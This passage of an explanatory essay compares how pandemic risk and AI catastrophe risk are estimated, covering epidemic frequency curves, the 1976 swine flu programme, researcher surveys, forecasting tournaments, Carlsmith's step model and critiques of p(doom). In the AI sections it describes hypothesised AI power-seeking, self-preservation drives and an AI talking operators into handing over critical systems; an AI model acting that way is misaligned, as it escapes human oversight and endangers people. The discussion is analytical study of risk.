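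For cases where the data are too thin, Lewis and colleagues recommended using fault trees and event trees to work out how accidents could unfold, saying plainly what is unknown, and not forcing numbers onto things nobody can quantify. An AI company that followed this advice might discover that all its safeguards depend on the same monitor, though it would not produce a p(doom).

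## How do pandemic planners prepare for outbreaks worse than any on record?

Pandemic planners have many more past disasters to learn from than nuclear planners do. But most recorded epidemics were small, and the few that killed millions matter most. Researchers therefore use the whole record to fit a curve of how often epidemics of each severity occur, then extend it to outbreaks worse than any on record.

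### A curve from four centuries of epidemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics that occurred between 1600 and 1945. It leaves out later epidemics, and any that vaccines or drugs ended, to show how diseases behave when medicine doesn't stop them. Records of the death toll survive for fewer than half of the epidemics. The paper defines an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 had the highest intensity in the data, killing 5.7 of every 1,000 people a year.

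The fitted curve falls slowly, so among severe epidemics, one ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Statisticians call this pattern a power law. Human height follows a very different pattern, in which a man of 2.5 metres is extremely rare and a man of 5 metres is impossible.

To get a yearly probability, the researchers combined the curve with the number of new epidemics per year, which has varied ninefold. The curve implies that roughly one epidemic in 300 is as intense as the 1918 influenza. Around 1918 there were about three new epidemics a year, so the world could expect one that bad every 91 years. At the lower rate seen between 2000 and 2019, the expected gap is 400 years, which is a yearly probability of 0.25%.

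Covid-19 was much less intense, and the same method gives an outbreak at least as bad every 59 years on average. The chance of one is therefore about 82% over 100 years, which the researchers count as a lifetime. The study's better-known figure, a 38% lifetime chance of experiencing a pandemic like Covid-19, is for a pandemic with eight times as many deaths, a rough guess at how many people Covid would have killed if nobody had tried to contain it.

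Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, put the chance of another pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 at 2% to 3% a year, or 18% to 26% a decade. They simulated many outbreaks, accounting for how viruses jump from animals to people and how travellers spread them, and counted how often deaths passed a given level. The two teams measured severity differently, but their estimates for a Covid-sized event differ by less than a factor of two.

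Estimates for much worse events are far less reliable. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues calculated that a pandemic killing most of humanity should occur at least once every 12,000 years, or nearly 1% a century, even if a vaccine arrives within a year. But such a pandemic would be almost 90 times as intense as the one in 1918, and nothing in the data shows that the curve keeps its shape at that intensity.

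### Why the average misleads

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average death toll was 4.9 million, but the median was 76,000. The Black Death killed about 137 million people, 39% of the total. Without it, the average would fall to about 3 million.

A distribution like this has a fat tail, meaning that extreme events are common enough to dominate the total. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that, among large epidemics, one with ten times as many deaths is only about four times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds more expected deaths than the one before. If this continued without limit, the average would be infinite, and the average of any real sample would keep jumping as new records were set. An epidemic can't kill more people than exist, so Cirillo and Taleb corrected for that limit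 and got an average of 7 million deaths. The plain average of past epidemics would have underestimated the risk.

Pascal's mugging is similar in that the stakes grow faster than the probability shrinks. But the world's population limits how many people an epidemic can kill, and the estimate of how fast the probability falls as death tolls rise is based on recorded deaths rather than a stranger's promise.

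The record may not be good enough to support such a precise claim about the tail. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal curve, which makes the most extreme events somewhat rarer, fits equally well. When Corral generated artificial epidemics from that curve, Cirillo and Taleb's tests did not distinguish them from the real ones. He also found large gaps in the data. The Black Death is the only entry between 735 and 1485, and ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people are missing.

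Corral shows how much the choice of curve matters by estimating the total deaths to expect from an epidemic that has already killed a million people. Based on the 18 recorded epidemics of that size, the estimate is 21 million. His log-normal curve gives 109 million, and the power law without a limit gives infinity. He agrees that the risk is enormous on either curve, so the dispute doesn't weaken the case for preparing, though it makes any exact spending figure look doubtful.

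A single old disaster can also distort estimates of yearly deaths. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises a widely cited average of 3.3 million because the 1918 influenza, which struck before antibiotics existed, raises it almost tenfold. The criticism is fair, but leaving out the worst event would also be a mistake. According to *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, epidemics that kill at least one person in 1,000 account for 94% of expected epidemic deaths, measured as a share of the world's population.

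### Engineered outbreaks

These curves don't cover viruses that someone has deliberately made more dangerous. Madhav and colleagues leave out attacks and laboratory accidents because modelling them would require information about what terrorists want and can do, and about safety practices in particular laboratories. They therefore call their figures a lower bound.

The historical record is little help in estimating the risk of a deliberate pandemic. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, but anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so the attack provides almost no evidence of how often someone will release a contagious pathogen or how many people it would kill. An attacker could also choose a combination of traits that rarely occurs in nature. Estimates therefore rest on expert judgement, as do those for nuclear war and AI-assisted biological attacks. In his 2020 book *The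 Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in 10,000 from natural pandemics and one in 30 from engineered ones. The second estimate is about 300 times the first and is based on much less data.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976, a new influenza virus related to the 1918 virus appeared among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Neustadt and Fineberg recount in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) that it killed one recruit, made 13 others ill or nearly ill, and may have infected 500, but that investigators found no spread beyond the camp. Many experts believed that pandemics came roughly once a decade and that the next was almost due.

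On 10 March the government's vaccine advisers met under David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC). According to the chapter *Sencer Decides*, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They didn't state or argue about these numbers at the meeting. In a memo to his superiors, Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" and recommended vaccinating the whole country, at an estimated cost of $134 million.

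David Mathews, the health secretary, reasoned that "unknown" must at least mean a probability above zero. In the chapter *Cooper Endorses*, he recalls thinking "that's enough for action if you know in time", because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the risk had been only 2% or 5%. One of the advisers, Reuel Stallones, later explained the decision with a simple table:

| | Pandemic | No pandemic |
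|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate everyone | harm prevented | no harm |
| Do nothing | avoidable harm | no harm |

In this table, vaccination is the better choice at any probability of a pandemic above zero, just as betting on God is in Pascal's. This is only because the table lists no harm from vaccination when no pandemic comes.

Another adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Only the decision to make the vaccine was urgent, because manufacturers grew it in hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters needed to produce the eggs. Sencer's memo combined making the vaccine and injecting it into a single "go or no go" decision.

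No pandemic came. The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, about a fifth of the population. Doctors then noticed that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, seemed unusually common among those vaccinated. Researchers later estimated about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinated people, or some 450 in all. Officials halted the programme on 16 December, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer. Public health officials lost credibility, according to the Bulletin of the World Health Organization's *Swine flu of 1976* (2009).

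A 2% chance of a pandemic was still high enough to justify making the vaccine. The 1918 influenza killed about 500,000 Americans. Suppose a new pandemic would have killed a tenth as many, and vaccination would have prevented half the deaths. At 2%, the programme would have saved 500 lives in expectation, at roughly $270,000 each. At 20%, the cost would have fallen to about $27,000 a life. The mistake was to start vaccinating people with no sign that the virus was spreading and no agreed point at which to reconsider.

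Sencer and Millar defended their decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argued that influenza might have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate against it, and that if it had spread, the benefits of vaccination would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré. They wrote that when lives are at stake, overreacting is better than underreacting. Their worry about speed was reasonable, since immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travellers can carry a virus across the country much sooner. But leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that, if they had been given the vaccine, they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of the virus reappearing.

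In their chapter *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend separating the decision to make a vaccine from the decision to use it. Officials could have made its use depend on a trigger that everybody understood, such as another outbreak of a given size. Asteroid planners now have such triggers, but in 1976 President Gerald Ford had only an "unknown" probability. After months without a new outbreak, the probability was still unknown, so it gave him no reason to change course.

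Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted the advisers to state their probabilities, although the doctors thought it unprofessional to put numbers on judgements they couldn't call scientific. Critics of p(doom) make much the same complaint. Neustadt and Fineberg answered that if one adviser says 2% and another says 20%, each has to explain why, which reveals their assumptions. If officials refuse to give numbers, the next best thing is to make them answer Alexander's question about what evidence would change the plan. Their argument seems right, and it means an estimate can be useful in a discussion even when it is too unreliable for a cost-benefit calculation.

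### Ranked high and still unprepared

The official Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's 2017 National Risk Register, its public list of possible emergencies, had warned that an influenza pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people. It listed new infectious diseases separately and expected them to kill up to 100. A government exercise in 2016 had already found that the country could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic.

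International warnings had little more effect. In 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank set up, found governments and aid organisations badly underprepared. It warned that the costs of controlling an epidemic could "completely overwhelm" existing emergency funding arrangements, according to The Week's *A world at risk*.

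Nobody in these cases had dismissed the risk as Pascalian. The register listed a pandemic as likely and severe enough to plan for, but that didn't ensure that anyone paid for the plan or tested it against a different virus. Part of the reason, Madhav and colleagues suggest, is that the benefits of preparing for a rare event are usually invisible, so politicians prefer to spend money on more frequent ones.

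### Preparing for an unknown virus

Britain's 2023 risk register put the chance of a pandemic at 5% to 25% over five years. Madhav and colleagues' yearly rate implies a 10% to 14% chance over the same period. The register's reasonable worst case, a bad but plausible scenario used for planning, was a respiratory disease that kills up to 840,000 people in Britain. Planners no longer assumed that the disease would be influenza.

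Some precautions depend heavily on guessing the disease correctly. Britain bought more than five million doses of H5 bird flu vaccine in 2024, which could save weeks at the start of a response if an H5 virus starts spreading between people. Those doses would be useless against a coronavirus, as Britain's stockpile of influenza drugs was in 2020. A narrow stockpile can still be worth buying when the danger is specific and delay would be harmful. The American stockpile of smallpox vaccine is an example, since routine vaccination ended decades ago and few young people are immune.

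Other precautions help in almost any outbreak. Laboratories that can sequence an unfamiliar virus are useful whether it came from a bat, a lab accident or an attacker, and good masks and clean indoor air protect people against many airborne diseases before anyone has identified them. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat being recognised. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genome to approval. To go faster, researchers are developing prototype vaccines for families of viruses, which they could adapt to a new member. An attacker might choose a virus that no prototype resembles, so the mission offers less protection against engineered outbreaks than natural ones.

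The value of these broad measures still depends on how likely severe pandemics are. According to Madhav and colleagues, better surveillance and vaccine production might bring only modest returns if severe pandemics come once a century, but could be very cost-effective if they come more often. Planners can make that comparison without knowing which virus is coming or the chance of human extinction.

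Sharing samples of a new virus quickly would also help against almost any disease, but governments are still negotiating how to share them. The World Health Assembly adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO, but countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs developed from them. In September 2026 one of the agreement's architects warned against delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush and that countries were still discussing which pathogens, laboratories and genetic databases the system should cover.

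After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits (quoted in News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The negotiators now aim to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). At Madhav and colleagues' rate, there is a 4% to 6% chance that another pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 begins in the two years between the agreement's adoption and that meeting.

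## Where do the probabilities of AI catastrophe come from?

The probabilities of AI catastrophe come from people's judgement, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate them from. Pandemic planners, by contrast, can fit a curve to four centuries of epidemics. Some people estimate the probability of the whole AI catastrophe directly, while others divide it into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. The estimates range from one in 30 million to about one half. Much of that range comes from asking different people about different events, but some of it comes from the wording of the question.

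### Surveying AI researchers

The most often quoted survey dates from the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Each participant got one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

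| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Both are accurate summaries, so a campaigner and a sceptic can quote the same survey and seem to disagree.

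The last row of the table is odd because the researchers who were asked the narrower question, about losing control of AI, gave higher answers. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The gap between the means is larger than chance would usually produce. The wording probably made one particular disaster easier to imagine.

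AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group that ran the survey, gives good reasons to doubt the common suspicion that the 5% median arose because worried researchers were keener to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. A few very worried researchers are therefore unlikely to have driven the result, but some of the 5% answers came from people who had barely considered the subject.

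AI Impacts also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind, so it is a mistake to report the figure as a 5% chance that everyone dies. The group ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can always switch off, and tended to think the risks were overstated. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety theory. Overall, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different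 goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as gaining power.

Field suggests that explaining such concepts would help. It might, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so the survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern. The survey was also small and had a 10% response rate, and it included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship. One result suggests that the two camps have fairly similar views on what to do. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

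### A tournament about the end of the world

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their numbers. The tournament offered money for good forecasts and for persuasive explanations.

One question was whether AI would cause human extinction, or cut the population below 5,000, by 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the spread of answers:

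| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median is eight times the superforecasters', but the experts disagreed even more among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times the lower one. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, whereas Hubinger's estimate four years later was above 10% within a decade.

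The forecasters' written explanations show that their numbers came from arguments about whether AI might, for example, talk human operators into handing over critical systems, or look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. A common argument for a low number was that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote jungles and on small islands. The forecasters weighed these scenarios more carefully than most people do, but, as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out, they had no quantitative model of how powerful AI would lead to disaster.

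Forecasting tournaments normally reward people for being right. This works badly for existential risks because, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, feedback about accuracy comes slowly. If AI killed everyone, nobody could be rewarded for predicting it. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants scored higher when those predictions were closer to the groups' actual answers.

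The idea is that if participants expect each other to think hard about the question, the best way to predict each other's answers is to think hard about it too. But participants may find easier clues. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. Superforecasters got higher scores than experts, mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. That could be because they have better judgement, or just because members of a fairly small community know how the others think.

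In both groups, people with higher scores gave lower estimates of the probability of extinction. This is a reason to trust the lower estimates only if people who are better at predicting their colleagues also tend to be better at predicting the year 2100, and nobody will know that for decades.

The organisers had hoped that argument would bring the two sides together, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither side had materially moved the other. Yet the tournament's most and least worried forecasters agreed surprisingly well about 45 shorter-term indicators. If they expect much the same things in the next few years, events in those years won't do much to settle their dispute.

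The results of shorter-term questions haven't settled it either. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the experts and superforecasters did equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

The choice of participants probably explains part of the gap. Many members of the effective altruism movement worry about AI, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to arguments about the end of the world.

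Another part comes from disagreement about how soon AI would become powerful. After the tournament, the organisers asked how likely extinction would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
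| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The figures cover only people who answered this later survey, so the first row differs from the medians for the whole tournament. The comparison is rough, because the second and third questions didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction. But the superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI. A good part of their optimism therefore came from doubting that AGI would arrive, so their 0.38% doesn't suit someone who no longer has that doubt.

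When asked how to divide extra money and research time between the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Even people who thought AI was very unlikely to cause extinction saw it as a relatively neglected problem.

### Forecasts since the tournament

Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry alongside strong forecasters. In the April–May 2026 survey, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

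In another wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters estimate the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and directly caused by AI. For many questions, they must also assume that AI progresses in a particular way. This improves on a single p(doom) because it separates beliefs about how fast AI will advance from beliefs about how dangerous it would then be.

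Even careful surveys are easy to misreport. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. The two differ because a forecaster who is certain that rapid progress won't happen could still expect 23% of the panel to say it had.

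The institute's most useful forecasts for policy concern a narrower danger. In 2025 it asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, along with 22 superforecasters, about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The estimate for a world with such models fell to 0.4% if governments also made companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers put strong safeguards on their models.

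These figures are also guesses, but they cover both the baseline risk and how much the safeguards would reduce it. Cutting the yearly probability from 1.5% to 0.4% would save at least 1,100 lives a year in expectation, which a government can compare with the cost of the safeguards.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can list the steps that would have to happen before a catastrophe, rather than judging the catastrophe as a whole. Each step gets a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the best-known such list in 2021. It concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation well enough to seek power.

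| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
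| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A list like this shows people where they disagree. Someone who is now certain that such systems will exist by 2070 can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the result to 7.9%. Someone who thinks safe systems will be easy to build can cut the third number from 40% to 10%, which lowers the result to 1.3%.

But the result is sensitive to small changes in these numbers. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Few people can tell whether their confidence in a claim like these is 40% or 50%, so the method can't distinguish a 2% risk from a 12% one. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10%.

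The number of steps also affects the estimate, because people tend to give middling probabilities to claims they are unsure about. Splitting one step into three can therefore lower the final probability even if the argument hasn't changed. A list of steps also covers only one route to disaster, so an overall estimate has to add the probability of any other route.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a charitable fund's contest, used a similar list to reach a much lower figure. Its author surveyed 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in AI risk. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe if somebody invents AGI. But the respondents disagreed widely about each step, and accounting for that spread lowered the essay's best estimate to 1.6%.

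A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a catastrophe takes three steps, and for each one a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. Each step averages 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. Now consider the eight possible combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Chance of this combination | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
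| 2 | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

Half the time the probability of catastrophe is below 1%, because one unlikely step makes the whole sequence unlikely. The essay is right that this is easy to miss. But the average over all eight combinations is still 12.5%, and an expected-value calculation uses the average. Spreading uncertainty over independent steps lowers the typical result without lowering the average. The 1.6% is a typical result, so it would be wrong to multiply it by the number of lives at stake.

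The essay's practical advice holds up better. If the risk is probably low but might be very high, it is worth spending money to find out which. The essay also doesn't treat 1.6% as negligible, and compares it to donating bone marrow to a stranger when the donor has a 1.6% chance of dying in the operation.

### Individual statements

Each probability that reaches the news usually comes from a single well-known person, and these probabilities often describe different events. In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years. In September 2026 he called 10% reasonable. If he was endorsing Hubinger's claim about the next decade, he had become considerably more worried, since a 10% risk in each of three decades amounts to about 27% over 30 years. A reader who remembers only "10%" would think he hadn't changed his mind.

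In September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going very badly, without specifying a time span. We can't say whether he was more or less worried than Hinton, because his figure might include outcomes that Hinton's doesn't, such as a dictator using AI to stay in power forever.

Christiano was unusually careful with his estimates. In April 2023 he published a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. Somebody could honestly quote any of the three as his p(doom). He also warned that he might say 50% one day and 33% the next without having learned anything. His September 2026 statement gave no percentage, so we can't tell from it whether his estimates had changed.

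### How the question changes the answer

**The estimates depend on what counts as a catastrophe.** Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, but a 2.13% chance that it would kill more than 10% of the population. An AI takeover that left a million people alive would not have counted as extinction in the tournament, but it would count as permanent disempowerment in the survey of researchers.

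The probability of catastrophe should be higher over a longer period, but people's estimates don't always reflect this. The researchers' median estimate was 5% both for the next 100 years and for all time. Either they thought almost all the danger lies in this century, or they paid little attention to the time span.

**Whether anybody tries to prevent it.** A forecast of what will happen takes into account the laws and safety research that people expect, so it should be lower than a forecast of what would happen without them. In March 2026 the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience a version of the researchers' question, with a note about AI development continuing unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The note can't explain the whole difference from the researchers' 5%, because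 the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, they answered by picking a range, and AI had advanced a lot since 2023.

The largest recorded effect of answer format comes from a survey of college graduates that accompanied the tournament. Asked for a percentage, 912 of them gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then answered by completing the phrase "1 in X". Their median answer was one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

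The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered. People are used to hearing percentages about elections and odds about lotteries, and each format may make a different range of answers seem sensible. An experiment that varied the format and the examples separately would help distinguish their effects.

AI Impacts doubts that the researchers who answered 5% meant something tiny. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to give a whole number would type 0 or 1. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other small probabilities, also gave answers at least as high as everyone else's. These points are a fair defence of the survey of researchers, but not of polls of the public, in which the same population can apparently give an answer of 2% or one in 30 million.

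The table below brings the main estimates together. Group estimates are medians, except for the 1.6%.

| Source | Event | Time span | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | none | survey | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | the same, through loss of control | none | survey | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | by 2100 | tournament | 3% |
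| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | by 2100 | tournament | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people | by 2100 | tournament | 2.13% |
| College graduates | extinction from AI | by 2100 | survey, percentages | 2% |
| College graduates | extinction from AI | by 2100 | survey, "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | extinction or disempowerment, AI unimpeded | not stated | survey, ranges | 40% to 60% |
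| Carlsmith, 2021 | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | by 2070 | six steps | 5%, later about 10% |
| *'Dissolving' AI Risk* | catastrophe from out-of-control AI, if AGI is invented | none | six steps with uncertainty | 1.6% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | none | personal judgement | 22% |
| Hinton, 2024 | extinction | 30 years | personal judgement | 10% to 20% |
| Amodei, 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | none | personal judgement | 25% |

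## Are these probabilities good enough to base policy on?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base policy on any of these estimates. They object to governments restricting AI because of these estimates, but not to people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise or companies using the forecasts privately.

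If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing their evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a probability isn't credible just because someone states it, and that there are only three known ways to defend one to a sceptic.

An insurer can estimate probabilities from past cases, such as the accident records of similar drivers. AI extinction has no good reference class of this kind. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't learn from any of them whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

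A forecaster may instead deduce the probability from a theory, as someone who knows that a die is fair can deduce the chance of a six. Physics helps forecasters do this for asteroids. With AI, the main unknowns are technical progress and how governments respond to it, and nobody has a theory that predicts either.

That leaves personal judgement, which people sometimes trust because the forecaster has been right before. But correctly predicting elections doesn't make someone's predictions about aliens credible. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is just as different from the questions on which forecasters earned their reputations.

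Both sides agree on much of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). They disagree about whether governments should therefore ignore the estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a political reason for ignoring these probabilities. They argue that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would impose a real sacrifice on the people and companies that benefit from them, and the government would owe them a stronger justification than a forecaster's hunch.

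This is a good principle, but it is harder to apply when one person's freedom endangers others. People who live near a proposed reactor can reasonably reject the owner's belief that it is safe, and regulators don't require them to prove that it will melt down. AI developers are in the reactor owner's position only if there is a decent reason to think their product is dangerous, though that reason doesn't have to be a numerical probability.

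### Forecasters F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer many questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. They then ask how many forecasts each must make before F has a 95% chance of the better score.

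Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster receives the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero. If she said 80%, she gets ln 0.8, or −0.22, if the event happened and ln 0.2, or −1.61, if it didn't.

G does worse than F only on the 1% of questions with a true probability below 1%, and on those she loses an average of 0.0025 points. Over all the questions, she loses an average of 0.000025 points. Luck typically moves the score on a single question by about half a point, 20,000 times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell F and G apart, and they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". Including the constants they leave out raises their estimate to about two billion.

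But they assume that F and G answer *different* questions, so F can fall behind just because her questions turned out badly. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores on every question whose true probability is above 1%, which removes most of the difference due to luck.

Let *D* be F's score minus G's on one question, and let ε be G's floor of 0.01. The average of *D* is about ε²/4, and its variance happens to be about ε²/4 too. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after *N* questions, her expected lead must be about 1.645 times its standard deviation:

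*N* × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(*N* × ε²/4), which gives *N* ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000.

The comparison depends only on questions with a true probability below 1%, which make up about 1,100 of those questions. An organiser who asked only about events that rare would therefore need about 1,100 questions.

| Test | Forecasts needed from each |
|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million |
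| Different questions, constants included | about 2 billion |
| Same questions | about 110,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 |

A cruder exaggeration can be detected even sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are almost impossible, and none of them happens. If each event had really had a 1% chance, the chance of none happening would have been less than 5%.

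So "undetectable" is too strong, and a forecasting organisation could run such a test if it asked enough questions about rare events. The result would still be little evidence about forecasts of AI extinction. The events have to be independent, and the outcomes of 300 questions about one war would mostly be correlated. Showing that one in 10,000 is too high takes about 30,000 events that don't happen, not 300. Skill at judging small chances of floods and coups also might not carry over to AI.

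Longer records exist for some rare political events. *Long range subjective probability* scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about periods of up to 25 years, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not border changes. Expertise can therefore help over decades, at least where there are precedents, but it does not yet offer such help with AI. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

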